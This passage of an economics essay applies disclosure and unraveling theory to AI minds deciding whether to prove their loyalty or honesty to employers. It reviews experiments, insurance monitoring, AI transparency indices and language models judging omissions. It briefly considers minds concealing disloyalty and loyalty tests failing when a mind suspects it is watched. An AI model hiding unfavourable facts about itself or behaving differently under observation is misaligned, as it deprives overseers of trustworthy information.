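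This disagreement does little to help a mind stay silent safely if it knows which audience it faces. At the shipping company, the most obedient minds prove their obedience, so silence suggests a mind that argues. The least obedient minds prove their independence at the bank, where silence suggests a mind that would obey even bad orders. Unraveling is complete at both firms, though it runs in opposite directions. A mind has a better chance of staying silent safely if it doesn't know who is listening.

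### Silence as the safe choice

In *Silence is safest*, Bond and Zeng (2022) study companies in this position. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also gives the example of a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns. Some voters may admire a high income, while others would more readily forgive the politician's low tax bill if the income was low too.

Not knowing the audience isn't enough to stop unraveling, because the politician can still work out how well disclosure would go on average, and the types with the best average will disclose first. Bond and Zeng's explanation also requires the sender to dislike risk.

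Suppose there are three equally common kinds of mind, and the two employers would pay them these daily wages:

| The mind obeys | Shipping company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | $100 | $0 |
| Every order that isn't criminal | $70 | $70 |
| Only orders it agrees with | $0 | $100 |

Each mind must decide whether to publish its proof or stay silent before it learns which employer will make it an offer. The law-abiding mind publishes because it then gets $70 from either employer, while a silent mind would get at most about $57, the average for all three kinds of mind. That leaves the two extreme kinds, and both employers pay a silent mind $50.

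Suppose the offer has a 60% chance of coming from the shipping company. If the fully obedient mind cares only about its average pay, it publishes, since $60 is more than $50, and the last mind is then exposed as well. But if the minds dislike risk and value a sum of money at its square root, $100 is worth 10 to them and $50 is worth about 7.1. A 60% chance of 10 is worth only 6, so the obedient mind stays silent. It would publish only if the chance of meeting the shipping company rose above about 71%. The mind that obeys only when it agrees has even less reason to publish, so both stay silent and neither employer can tell them apart.

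Bond and Zeng find more generally that extreme types stay silent and intermediate types disclose. Silence becomes more common as senders become more risk-averse, and less common as audiences do. If the two employers were risk-averse enough to pay only $30 for a silent mind, silence would be worth about 5.5 to the obedient mind, so it would publish instead.

*If Not Certain Be Vague*, a study of companies' climate reports, supports the theory. Companies left more questions blank, or answered them vaguely, when more of their shares belonged to institutions that had not publicly asked for climate information. Companies with very good or very bad environmental records were especially likely to do this. Financial analysts tended to ask more questions about climate the year after such responses.

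Bond and Zeng also cite findings that top business schools are the least likely to publicize their rankings and that the restaurants with the best hygiene grades often don't post them. These findings fit their theory less well, because almost all diners agree that a clean kitchen is better.

For a mind, the protection is fairly fragile. A third employer, perhaps a hospital, might want only the law-abiding kind. It would know that a silent mind is one of the two extremes, and it wouldn't need to know which. The protection also depends on the proof being public. Bond and Zeng find that companies disclose less when rules make them disclose to everybody at once. The obedient mind would risk nothing if it could prove its obedience to the shipping company alone. The demonstration with the colored balls was private in this way. A proof that keeps a secret from third parties therefore makes it harder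 for a mind to refuse the party asking for it.

Copying also weakens the protection. If a thousand copies of a mind apply to different employers and share their earnings, each can more or less count on getting the average.

### Facts that help the audience raise the price

A mind may also have nothing to gain by revealing a fact, whatever the fact is. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study such cases in *From Design to Disclosure*. As in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the sender can prove any true statement about its type, exact or vague. The payoffs differ, because Ali, Kleiner and Zhang assume that a sender never does better by revealing its exact type than by leaving the audience unsure.

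The leading example is a customer facing a monopolist, such as an em that rents computing time from the only provider. The em's private type is the most it would pay for a month, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The provider has no costs. If it learns nothing about the em, it charges $50, the price that brings in the most money on average. An em that would pay $80 rents at that price and is $30 better off. If it proved its limit, the provider would charge $80 and the em would gain nothing. An em with a limit of $30 won't rent at $50, but proving its limit wouldn't help, because the provider would then charge exactly $30. No em gains from proving its limit, so all of them can stay silent.

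Full disclosure is possible too. If the provider charges $100 to anyone who doesn't prove an exact limit, ems gain nothing by staying silent and might as well reveal everything. Outcomes in between are also possible. Ems with limits between $25 and $50 could prove only that they would pay at most $50, and the provider's best price for that group is $25. Those with limits between $12.50 and $25 could prove only that they would pay at most $25, and they would be charged $12.50, and so on down. The ems would then gain about $16.70 each on average, compared with $12.50 when nobody proves anything, and the provider would earn more as well. Here a narrow proof gets poorer ems a price they can afford without revealing exactly what they would pay, as its supporters hope.

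Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an outsider knows every sender's type and can commit to a rule for what to tell the audience. For any average payoffs the outsider could achieve, some equilibrium of voluntary disclosure comes as close to them as desired. The theorem needs two more assumptions. First, among the types able to make any given statement, there must be one that none of the others would want to be taken for. The audience can then deter unexpected statements by assuming they come from that type. Second, types must vary continuously, and slight changes in the audience's beliefs must be able to steer its choice without changing it much.

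None of this contradicts the classical result, because the trustworthiness example breaks the rule that revealing never helps. A mind with a perfect score gets 0.5 in a silent crowd and 1 on its own. Grossman's seller without competitors disclosed everything because it set the price and could charge more for proven quality. The em has to take the price that it is offered. (Ali and colleagues note that their assumption still holds if the customer sometimes gets to name the price instead.)

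So this escape covers facts that tell the other side how much it can take, such as the lowest wage a mind would accept or how badly it needs the job. It doesn't cover loyalty when several firms bid for loyal minds. It might if a town has one employer that hires everybody and pays each mind just enough to keep it from leaving, because a loyal mind there has no reason to prove its loyalty. Even where the escape applies, a provider that can make everyone expect the $100 price will still learn everything.

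### When the firm can only say yes or no

In the classical examples, the audience adjusts its payment to every small change in its beliefs, but many real decisions have only a few possible outcomes. Suppose a firm gives an applicant access to its clients' accounts only if the applicant's expected score is at least 0.75. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the minds that score above 0.5 average 0.75. The firm will therefore accept them all if each proves only that it scores above 0.5. A mind that scores 0.9 could prove its exact score, but it has no reason to because the firm would accept it anyway.

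Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work out which types can pool like this when the audience has only a few options. In their example a buyer chooses between nothing, a product, and the product with an add-on. The same numbers work for a firm that can reject a mind, give it an ordinary job if its expected score is at least 0.5, or give it the keys if its expected score is at least 0.75. Suppose an ordinary job is worth half as much to a mind as the keys. The best equilibrium for the minds, on average, is then rather odd:

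| Score | What the mind gets |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Nothing |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | The keys |
| 0.3125 to 0.6875 | An ordinary job |
| 0.6875 to 1 | The keys |

Every mind that gets the keys proves that its score is in one of those two ranges, and the scores in those ranges average exactly 0.75. A mind that scores 0.6 may resent seeing a mind that scores 0.3 get the keys, but it can't truthfully say that its score is in either range, and proving its own score would get it only the ordinary job it already has. A quarter of minds get nothing, compared with half if the firm knew every score.

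Such a pool lasts as long as the firm accepts it and no member could get something better by proving its exact score. If an ordinary job were worth 0.6 times as much as the keys, the plan that looks best for the minds would give ordinary jobs to some that score above 0.75. Those minds would prove their scores and take the keys instead, so the plan fails and the minds have to settle for a less favorable one.

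Full disclosure is still an equilibrium here, and a firm will get it by reading every vague statement as the worst it could mean. Competition is probably a bigger threat to the pool. If two minds want one set of keys, the one that scores 0.9 has a strong reason to show that it is better than the one that scores 0.7. The pool is also harder to sustain when a firm can vary pay, hours and supervision, because the firm then has far more than three options. The pool seems safest where there are plenty of identical posts with a fixed wage, or where the decision is yes or no, such as whether to let a traveler into a country.

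### Good news that looks desperate

An em with ten years of excellent references begins a job interview by proving that it has never stolen from an employer. The firm had not suspected theft and now wonders why the em raised the subject.

An example from Harbaugh and To explains this suspicion. Suppose the only available certificate shows that a mind scores at least 0.4. The firm also has a private report on each mind, which is favorable with a probability equal to the mind's score. If no mind shows the certificate, the firm estimates a score of 2/3 after a favorable report and 1/3 after an unfavorable one. A mind that scores 0.9 then gets an average estimate of about 0.63, and one that scores 0.4 gets about 0.47. If a mind unexpectedly shows the certificate and the firm assumes it only just qualified, the estimate is 0.4. Every mind that qualifies can expect a higher estimate by withholding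 the certificate, so none of them shows it.

The firm has reason to make this assumption, because a mind that scores 0.9 can count on a favorable report while a mind that scores 0.4 can't. The weakest minds that qualify therefore have the most to gain from the certificate. If the reports are better at identifying the very best minds, there can also be an equilibrium where minds that score from 0.4 to about 0.87 show the certificate and those above don't.

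Harbaugh and To found something similar among economics professors with PhDs at universities in one American state. At universities with doctoral programs, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr." in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. On course syllabi, the figures were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. Using the title takes no effort, and nobody doubts that they have the degree.

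Minds can be modest in this way only if the standard is easy and the audience already thinks fairly well of them. If the certificate required a score above 0.5, every mind that qualified would show it, because even the weakest of them would be better off with the most suspicious audience. Minds with an unfavorable reputation also do better by disclosing, so a new AI system from an unknown developer would be worse off withholding favorable safety test results. Finer grades also force disclosure. If there is a second certificate for scores above 0.6, the minds that earn it will show it. Minds that show nothing then look worse, so those scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 show the first certificate.

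This escape mostly disappears once a mind can prove its exact score, because exact scores are the finest grades possible. It would last longer for facts that are coarse by nature, such as never having been convicted of theft. Even for those facts, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone who has the certificate shows it, and once that is normal, a mind that withholds its certificate out of modesty looks like one that doesn't qualify.

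### Which facts divide people?

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most popular request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People openly disagreed about how human an AI should seem and about guardrails, the limits on what it will say or do. Few mentioned obedience, and nearly all who did favored it, but they imagined an AI that would obey them. The shipping owner might not want a competitor's mind to be obedient.

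Honesty and harmlessness divide people less than obedience does, but people still disagree about what they mean. Some respondents who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A mind could prove that it meets one of these standards and still disappoint people who wanted another. Likewise, some people see a refusal to discuss weapons as harmless, while others see it as censorship. But hardly any employer wants a mind that will lie to it or rob it. Disagreement on those points is too rare to excuse a mind's silence, and they are the facts an employer would most want proved.

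Religion, politics and personal loyalties divide people much more. A mind that has to address the whole public at once can often keep these private, and its silence will be hard to interpret. Silence is easier to interpret within a group that agrees. A political party that hires only believers will wonder whether an applicant who won't prove its beliefs disagrees with the party, while a rival party will wonder whether the same applicant agrees with it.

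## Do people in practice treat silence as bad news?

In most of the experiments and markets that economists have studied, people think somewhat worse of someone who withholds a fact, but still think too well of them. A mind with a poor score can then do better by staying silent than by proving its score, so unraveling stops early.

Sellers may stay silent for reasons such as cost or a lack of proof, so a market with little disclosure doesn't show that buyers are naive. Laboratory experiments can remove those reasons.

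### Secret numbers

The experiment by Jin and colleagues almost exactly matches the example with the five minds. A computer gave one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number for free or skip, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number, knowing that a blank message meant the sender had chosen to skip. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

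In theory, senders should report every number from 2 up, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see a blank. Some players learned the true number after every round, while the others learned it only if the sender reported it. Over all 45 rounds, they behaved like this:

| | No feedback | Feedback after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 50% |
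| Senders who reported a 3 | 80% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.26 | 1.90 |

The receivers treated silence as bad news, but not bad enough. Someone who drew no conclusion from a blank would guess 3, the average of all the numbers, and receivers without feedback went about three fifths of the way from there to the truth. If a 1 stands for a trustworthiness score of 0 and a 5 for a score of 100, these receivers would pay a silent mind about $32 a day, when the silent minds were worth about $19. At that wage, a mind that scores 25 does better by staying silent.

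After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked receivers how often senders had reported each number. Receivers knew that almost nobody reported a 1. But receivers without feedback thought senders had reported only about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they overestimated how often a sender who reported nothing had a 2. Senders without feedback predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average.

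Most players switched between the two roles, and many who shrewdly hid their own low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers when a sender disclosed nothing. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's job is harder because it requires hypothetical thinking. A sender only has to compare their number with the guess the receiver will probably make if they stay silent, but a receiver has to work out what a sender would have done with each of the five numbers. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes the error as partly ignoring the link between what senders know and whether they disclose it.

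When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten for one extra decision, receivers still lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Results were also similar in a version with ten numbers, where receivers guessed 3.4 on average after a blank and the true number averaged 2.6.

Feedback did make guesses more accurate. Receivers who saw the true number every round guessed 2.19 on average after a blank in the first 15 rounds and 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. They learned mainly from guessing too high. At the later guess, a silent mind would get about $12, almost exactly what it was worth, so the mind with a score of 25 would do better to prove it. Yet a third of the senders who drew a 2 in the last five rounds hid it.

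Jin and colleagues also showed players how often everyone in the session had reported each number, which is enough to work out the average of the unreported numbers. Players' guesses after silence still didn't fall. Similarly, a firm that reads a report on the dangers of silent applicants might keep hiring them until a few have stolen from it.

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for a cereal's crunchiness, which buyers can judge by eating it, than for a salad dressing's fat content. Disloyalty is at least as hard to notice as fat content, so people may be slow to learn to treat silence about loyalty as bad news.

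These receivers judged silent senders much less harshly than the imaginary employers judged silent applicants, preferring someone with an F to someone who wouldn't reveal their lowest grade. One likely reason is that refusing to answer an employer might reflect on a person's character, while a random number doesn't. Receivers in the number game also rewarded candor slightly. When senders reported a 1, receivers guessed between 1.25 and 1.53 on average, although they knew the answer was 1 and lost money by guessing higher. Jin and colleagues think they may have felt sorry for people who had been honest about a bad number. An audience may therefore underestimate how bad a hidden fact is and still dislike the person for hiding it.

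### Workers with health certificates

Senders may also fail to disclose when the audience makes no mistakes. Benndorf, in *Privacy and Economics*, describes an experiment, published with Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann in 2015, in which 204 people in Berlin played workers in groups of six. Each worker was randomly assigned a productivity and could reveal it at a cost of 100. Those who revealed were paid their productivity minus the cost. Those who stayed silent were each paid the average productivity of the silent workers in their group. No person played the employer, so this average was never misjudged.

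In one version, the instructions called productivity a number and asked only for a yes or a no. In the other, they called it the worker's health and offered a health certificate for sale. Each group played three sets of productivities five times each. In the set where unraveling should go furthest, everyone but the least productive worker should reveal. These are the shares that did:

| Productivity | Neutral version | Health version |
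|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 10% |
| 448 | 35% | 32% |
| 510 | 71% | 44% |
| 551 | 78% | 65% |
| 582 | 91% | 81% |
| 607 | 96% | 85% |

Benndorf explains the pattern mainly by how many steps ahead people think. The worker with 607 can see at once that they would gain by revealing. The worker with 448 gains by revealing only if all the better workers do, and needs five steps of reasoning to expect that.

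But many workers with 448 may have been right to stay silent. Revealing would leave them with 348. If everyone above them revealed, silence would pay only 324, the average of 200 and 448. But some didn't reveal, and at the rates of revealing in the neutral version, silence would pay about 365 on average if the others chose independently. A worse worker can therefore gain by staying silent if a few better ones also do, whatever their reasons.

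The health wording made people more secretive, even though the "health" was a random number and nobody's real privacy was at stake. In theory, half of the workers across all three sets should reveal, but only 41% did in the neutral version and 36% in the health version. Among workers who should have revealed, 21% stayed silent in the neutral version and 34% in the health version. People might be even more reluctant to show a real brain scan, though they would probably also have more to gain.

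Benndorf and his colleagues point out that unraveling may go further outside the laboratory. Their workers all chose at once, so they had to predict what the others would do. Applicants who can see that everyone else is already attaching a certificate don't need five steps of reasoning. People may also be more eager to prove a merit they earned than one they were randomly assigned.

In a follow-up experiment, people played the employers and bid for workers, and revealing cost almost nothing. Disclosure rose sharply, as theory predicts, but the least productive workers still revealed too little, partly because employers bid less competitively for workers who had revealed their productivity. A mind likewise has more reason to stay silent if proving a favorable fact earns it less than that fact is worth.

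Competition among senders, by contrast, seems to increase disclosure. In another experiment, senders who competed disclosed significantly more than senders who didn't, even though receivers were about equally naive. A job applicant usually has rivals, so even a firm that isn't suspicious of silence can prefer the applicant who showed it something good.

### People who won't sell

Some people may stay silent because they value privacy for its own sake. In a separate experiment, Benndorf and Normann offered to buy participants' personal data, which a large German telecommunications company would use for marketing. About five in six would sell their contact details, at prices as low as €5, but the rest wouldn't sell even for €50.

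Suppose that one mind in six refuses on principle to prove anything, whatever its score, and that everyone else can prove their score for free. A perfectly rational audience treats these refusers like minds that have no proof, so the formula for that case applies. The square root of 1/6 is about 0.41, and 0.41 divided by 1.41 is 0.29, so the audience assigns silent minds a score of 0.29 instead of zero. The refusers, who score 0.5 on average, lose an average of 0.21 by refusing, and low scorers who also stay silent gain.

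This extrapolates far beyond the experiment. Someone who won't sell an address for €50 might well take a loyalty test for a job that pays €50,000. When refusing means giving up more money, fewer people will refuse, and a larger share of those who do may have something to hide.

### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

Until 1994, American food producers could mostly choose whether to print nutrition figures on their packages. Alan Mathios (2000) studied supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a law made the figures compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label, while most of the fattier ones didn't. The producers of low-fat dressings disclosed, as theory predicts, but unraveling then stopped, even though the unlabeled dressings still varied a good deal in fat content.

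After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. If shoppers had assumed that any dressing without a label was as fatty as a dressing can be, the new labels could not have lowered their opinion of it. Some of them must have thought better of it than it deserved. (The labels may also have made people pay more attention to fat in general, so not all of the lost sales need reflect earlier naivety.)

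Shoppers may have drawn no conclusion from the missing label because they didn't notice it was missing. In the number game, the blank was the only thing on the screen to think about. A shopper looks at a whole shelf of bottles, and nothing on an unlabeled one shows that its maker had the figures and chose not to print them.

In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide after each inspection whether it would publish their hygiene grade online. Publishing was free, but only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Some very clean restaurants withheld their grades, perhaps because they felt no need to boast, but restaurants with poor grades disclosed less often than those with good ones, and many kept their customers. Benndorf cites a study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie of Los Angeles, where diners became more sensitive to hygiene once restaurants had to display grade cards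 in their windows.

Films that studios release without first showing them to critics tend to be worse than average. Jin and colleagues cite research indicating that moviegoers don't fully take this into account. People who look for reviews can easily notice that there are none, but many people choose films from trailers.

These products are cheap, and a mistake costs the buyer little. An employer choosing someone to guard its clients' accounts has more reason to ask what a candidate has left out. Still, the tenfold payments in the laboratory suggest that higher stakes alone don't make people reason better about silence.

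### Monitors in cars

Car insurance is closer to the case of a mind that could prove its character. Insurers have long used facts such as age and past accidents to guess how carefully a customer drives. A small device in the car can now record speed, hard braking and late-night driving, and the driver decides whether to accept one.

Peppet describes an early program at Progressive, a large American insurer, that cut premiums by up to 25% for drivers whose records looked safe. It was available in forty states but had enrolled only about ten thousand customers. Peppet worried that refusing a monitor would eventually amount to admitting bad driving. That hasn't clearly happened. In 2023 the market research firm J.D. Power reported that 17% of American car insurance customers were in such programs, more than twice the share in 2016 but still a small minority.

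Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) used data on individual drivers to study a program at a major American insurer. (This is a different Jin from the one who ran the number game.) Customers could let the insurer monitor their driving for a few months in exchange for a possible discount later. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, as unraveling theory predicts, but most customers declined and paid the ordinary premium.

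It is hard to tell whether drivers who decline a monitor now pay more than they would if monitors didn't exist, because premiums change for many reasons. An example shows why refusing might be cheap at first. Suppose the average driver costs an insurer $1,000 a year in claims, and the fifth of drivers who accept a monitor cost $800 on average. The others then cost $1,050 on average. An insurer that fully accounted for this would charge them only 5% more than before, which many people might pay to keep a device out of their car. If four fifths of drivers accept instead, at an average cost of $900, the remaining fifth cost $1,400 on average. The fair premium for refusers is then a third higher than when only a fifth accepted, even for a driver who refuses on principle and has done nothing different.

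The insurer can discover this by counting the claims of customers who declined, without any hypothetical thinking. In the number game, receivers learned from seeing the truth after each round, and an insurer gets that kind of feedback from thousands of drivers every year. A large employer could learn the same way if it recorded which hires had offered a loyalty proof and which later stole, and if it caught enough of the thieves. A family couldn't learn this way from hiring one nanny.

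Dispositions are also hard to measure with a monitor, because monitoring can change behavior. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers became about 30% safer while the monitor was running. A Progressive customer told a reporter that he was on his best behavior because he knew he was being watched. Staged loyalty tests have the same weakness when the mind suspects a test.

### What AI companies leave out

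The companies that build AI systems also decide what to disclose about them. Academic researchers have scored these disclosures since October 2023. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the first edition of the index used 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as the data, labor and computing power behind a model. The researchers scored what ten companies had already published and let the companies object before publishing the results. For the second edition, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Some of these reports contained information the companies had never published before.

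The index gives a company no credit for a fact it doesn't disclose, however favorable. In effect, its scores build in a skeptical inference that readers might not draw themselves. The index also lets readers see that a company hasn't disclosed something, whereas they could easily overlook a missing label on a bottle.

This seemed to work at first, as the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition to 58 in the second. But it fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, although the researchers had also changed many of the questions. In that edition, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the best-known developers were mostly in the middle.

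There is little sign that these companies have lost customers by staying silent. IBM is not the leading seller of AI models despite its excellent score, and the most widely used developers are far from the most open. The buyers include large corporations with lawyers and technical staff, so consumer naivety doesn't fully explain this. Buyers may care more about what a model can do than about what its developer trained it on.

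The companies also have good reasons other than bad news to keep quiet. A full account of the training data might help competitors, or authors who want to sue for copyright infringement. A buyer who knows this can't conclude much when a company doesn't disclose its data. But buyers would want proof that a model is honest, and that proof might give rivals nothing to copy. The low scores on the index are therefore weak evidence that a developer could keep quiet about honesty without losing business.

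### When software reads the application

Employers and insurers increasingly use software to judge applications and claims, so a mind's silence may be interpreted by another AI system. Early evidence suggests that machines don't do the reasoning about silence that people find tiring.

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play both sides of a game about recruitment, insurance claims or used cars. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and could report, omit or lie about each one in a message. The receiver could check a few claims, at a cost, and then estimated every fact, including the missing ones. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below the average the receiver's estimates of the missing facts fell, weighting the facts by importance.

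With 12 facts, all five models slightly lowered their estimates of facts the sender left out. With 24 facts, senders left out at least half of what mattered to them, weighted by importance. But three of the receivers (Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) estimated the missing facts at about the average or slightly above it, so they seem to have drawn no unfavorable conclusion from silence. A careful reader should have made lower estimates, though not the lowest possible, because senders in this game had to give something up to make a claim.

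In a further test with one pair of models, Mahmud and colleagues varied how far the receiver could rely on what it read. When the receiver could check anything the sender disclosed, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead, as one would expect with a trusting audience. But the receiver was more pessimistic about missing facts when it couldn't check claims. The theory predicts the reverse, because silence is most damning when the sender could easily have proved something good.

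Language models also have trouble noticing that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify what had been left out of a text. They did poorly, especially when there were few omissions, but much better when a placeholder marked each one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check medical notes. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission leaves nothing on the page to point to. When a panel reviewed possible errors in the notes, it confirmed 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions.

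None of these studies had people play the same games, so they can't show whether models are more or less skeptical than people. The models in the game were also mostly small, fast ones from 2025, and much stronger models now exist. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found better reasoning in a different setting, where models saw the evidence from old London criminal trials a piece at a time. The larger models changed their estimates of guilt roughly as probability theory recommends. But the models eventually saw all the evidence, so this doesn't test what they conclude when someone holds evidence back.

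Cheng and colleagues also found that large models could follow instructions to update their beliefs in particular ways, such as giving too much weight to what they already believed. An employer could therefore probably get its software to count silence against applicants as heavily as it liked. Nobody seems to have tested this with silent job applicants, but the software wouldn't need to do much reasoning. The application form could have a box for the loyalty proof, and even a weak model can detect an empty box. The employer could then tell the model to give any applicant who left the box empty the lowest score, or to reject them without reading further.

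A software rule that treats silence as bad news could spread faster than skepticism spreads among people. In the laboratory, each receiver had to learn skepticism from many bad guesses, and some never did. But one software company could put the rule into a hiring program that thousands of employers use, including some that had never thought about what silence means. Applicants who left a question blank would then no longer benefit from a busy or trusting recruiter at any of these employers.

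## Can customs against asking and telling protect private thoughts?

A hiring program that rejects applicants who don't provide a proof of loyalty is useful only if good applicants provide one. If the best applicants withhold it too, a missing proof is no evidence of disloyalty, and an employer that insists on one will have trouble hiring anyone. People already keep many facts private in this way. They could easily and legally prove these facts, but it would be rude or odd to bring them up.

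### Not asking, not telling and never answering

Employers don't usually ask applicants whether they love their spouses, so an applicant who doesn't mention the subject hasn't refused to answer and may never have thought of it. But this custom against asking doesn't stop applicants from volunteering the information. The firm in the example with five minds never asked for proof, and silence collapsed anyway. Peppet tells of a student who found out that another woman was telling every interviewer she didn't want children in the next five years. The other woman offered no proof, but the student felt she had to say something similar, true or not, in case interviewers held her silence against her.

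A custom against volunteering favorable facts keeps people who have them quiet, so other people's silence doesn't reveal that they lack them. *Why Don't Applicants Volunteer Their Test Scores?*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, gives an example. American employers who ask for test scores risk a discrimination lawsuit, but applicants can apparently offer them safely, and almost nobody does. Caplan recalls a 1995 career seminar where a student put impressive exam scores on a mock resume and a law professor said to delete them. Including the scores showed that the student was clever, but also that the student didn't know this "simply isn't done." The custom stops working when an employer asks for the scores. In a follow-up post, a reader reports that finance and consulting firms were asking for SAT scores in 1998.

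The custom also doesn't stop other people from boasting on your behalf. In Harbaugh and To's study of economics professors, staff had recorded 23 of the voicemail greetings. They used the professor's title in 13 of them, and did so about as readily at universities where professors rarely used it themselves as at other universities. An AI system could likewise follow the custom and say nothing about its honesty while its developer published the proof.

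Someone who expects questions can refuse to answer all questions of a certain kind, whatever the answer would be. During the Cold War, the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, even if it carried none. The CIA gave the same answer in 1975 when a journalist asked for records of its efforts to keep the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Americans now call such an answer a Glomar response.

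A custom against asking and telling protects private thoughts only if minds with harmless answers refuse as reliably as everyone else. Suppose one mind in 100 is disloyal, and disloyal minds always refuse to discuss their loyalty. If loyal minds always refuse too, a mind that refuses has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the same as before anyone asked. If only one loyal mind in ten refuses, the chance is about 9%. If only one in a hundred does, it is about 50%.

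Those who refuse to answer can be turned away even when their refusal reveals nothing. In 1985 New Zealand's government, which had decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports, turned away an American destroyer because the United States wouldn't say whether the ship carried any. Similarly, a firm that gives its clients' keys only to minds with an expected score of at least 0.75 will turn away a silent mind whose expected score is 0.5.

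### The price of declining

People who directly decline a question can also lose the other person's trust and liking, according to *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020), which reports eight experiments. Maurice Schweitzer, one of the researchers, adds in Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020) that interviewers draw conclusions about the answer too, for instance that an applicant who won't say what other offers they have probably has none.

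Schweitzer recommends answering with another question. In an earlier report on the experiments, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017) found that this can avoid some of the drawbacks of an honest answer, a lie or an open refusal. They suggest that it works because people feel obliged to answer questions, so the other person starts answering the new one and the conversation moves on. This is good advice for an interview, but it doesn't help with an application form, where there is no one to distract.

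An established rule should make refusing less damaging, because the person asking can attribute the refusal to the rule. Nobody thinks worse of a doctor who won't discuss another patient. But establishing a rule takes many refusals, and the first loyal minds to refuse would look like the disloyal ones.

### How a custom collapses

A custom against volunteering lasts only if those who break it lose something, such as a friendship or a good reputation. Suppose again that proof is free and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If every mind that tells suffers the same fixed sanction, the sanction has the same effect as a cost of proof. Only minds with scores above twice the sanction disclose, so a sanction of 0.2 keeps 40% of minds silent.

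But disapproval mostly comes from people who still keep the custom, so it should weaken as they become fewer. Suppose the sanction is k times t, where t is the share of minds still silent. The audience again pays silent minds their average score, t/2. A mind with score x gets x − kt if it tells and t/2 if it doesn't. It therefore tells when

x > t(k + 1/2).

The right-hand side is the new threshold. If k is 0.6, the share of silent minds grows by a tenth each round. Starting from half, it rises to 55%, then 60.5%, and eventually everyone is silent. If k is 0.4, the share shrinks by a tenth each round. Even if everyone is silent at first, the top tenth tell in the first round, and after 22 rounds fewer than 10% are still silent.

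The table compares the two kinds of sanction, starting with everyone silent:

| Sanction when everyone is silent | Final share silent if the sanction is fixed | Final share silent if it weakens as minds tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.49 | 98% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0% |

If a fixed sanction drops from 0.51 to 0.49, only the best 2% of minds tell, but the same drop in k eventually destroys the custom. k could fall without anyone becoming more tolerant. If k is 0.6 and jobs become worth 25% more, while disapproval hurts no more than before, k falls to 0.48 relative to the new pay. The custom then declines slowly at first. About 82% of minds are still silent after ten rounds, so the custom may look healthy long after it has become certain to fail.

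A custom of silence can fail faster if people show disapproval only when they expect others to back them up. Suppose the sanction for telling is 0.7 times the square of the share of minds that stay silent. When everyone is silent, even a perfect mind would keep only 0.3 by telling, compared with 0.5 by staying silent. If the best quarter of minds broke the custom, the sanction would still be strong enough to bring some of them back, and the custom would recover. If more than about 29% broke it, the sanction would be too weak to keep the rest from following.

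A custom that has collapsed completely is hard to restore, because when everyone tells, nobody is left to disapprove. k then makes no difference until some minds stop telling for another reason.

### Students who hide their grades

At many leading American business schools, students agree not to show employers their grades. *Grade Non-Disclosure* (Gottlieb and Smetters, 2011) found such agreements at most of the 15 most selective schools and at none of those ranked from 20th to 50th. At Wharton, about 95% of students voted for the agreement each year, although the faculty openly opposed it. Federal law lets students release their own grades, but by custom they generally don't volunteer them, and employers, who are often alumni, generally don't ask.

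Gottlieb and Smetters explain the vote by the difference between the average student and the median one. Suppose five students' work would be worth $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $140,000 and $190,000 a year. If employers can't tell them apart, each gets the average, $120,000. Three of the five do better that way, so they outvote the other two. Hiding grades also lets them study less. Gottlieb and Smetters argue that the most selective schools attract a few exceptional students who pull the average far above the median, so the majority there has the most to gain. Future doctors, lawyers and accountants have to study for licensing exams anyway, so hiding their grades would save them less work.

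This explains why students adopt the agreement, but not why the student worth $190,000 keeps to it. Some schools have punished violations. INSEAD, a business school based in France, disciplined both students and recruiters who broke its policy. Harvard once disciplined students too, but by 2005 it had stopped requiring them to accept nondisclosure, amid doubts that the requirement was legal. Elsewhere the sanction is mostly the disapproval of classmates, who will be useful contacts for decades.

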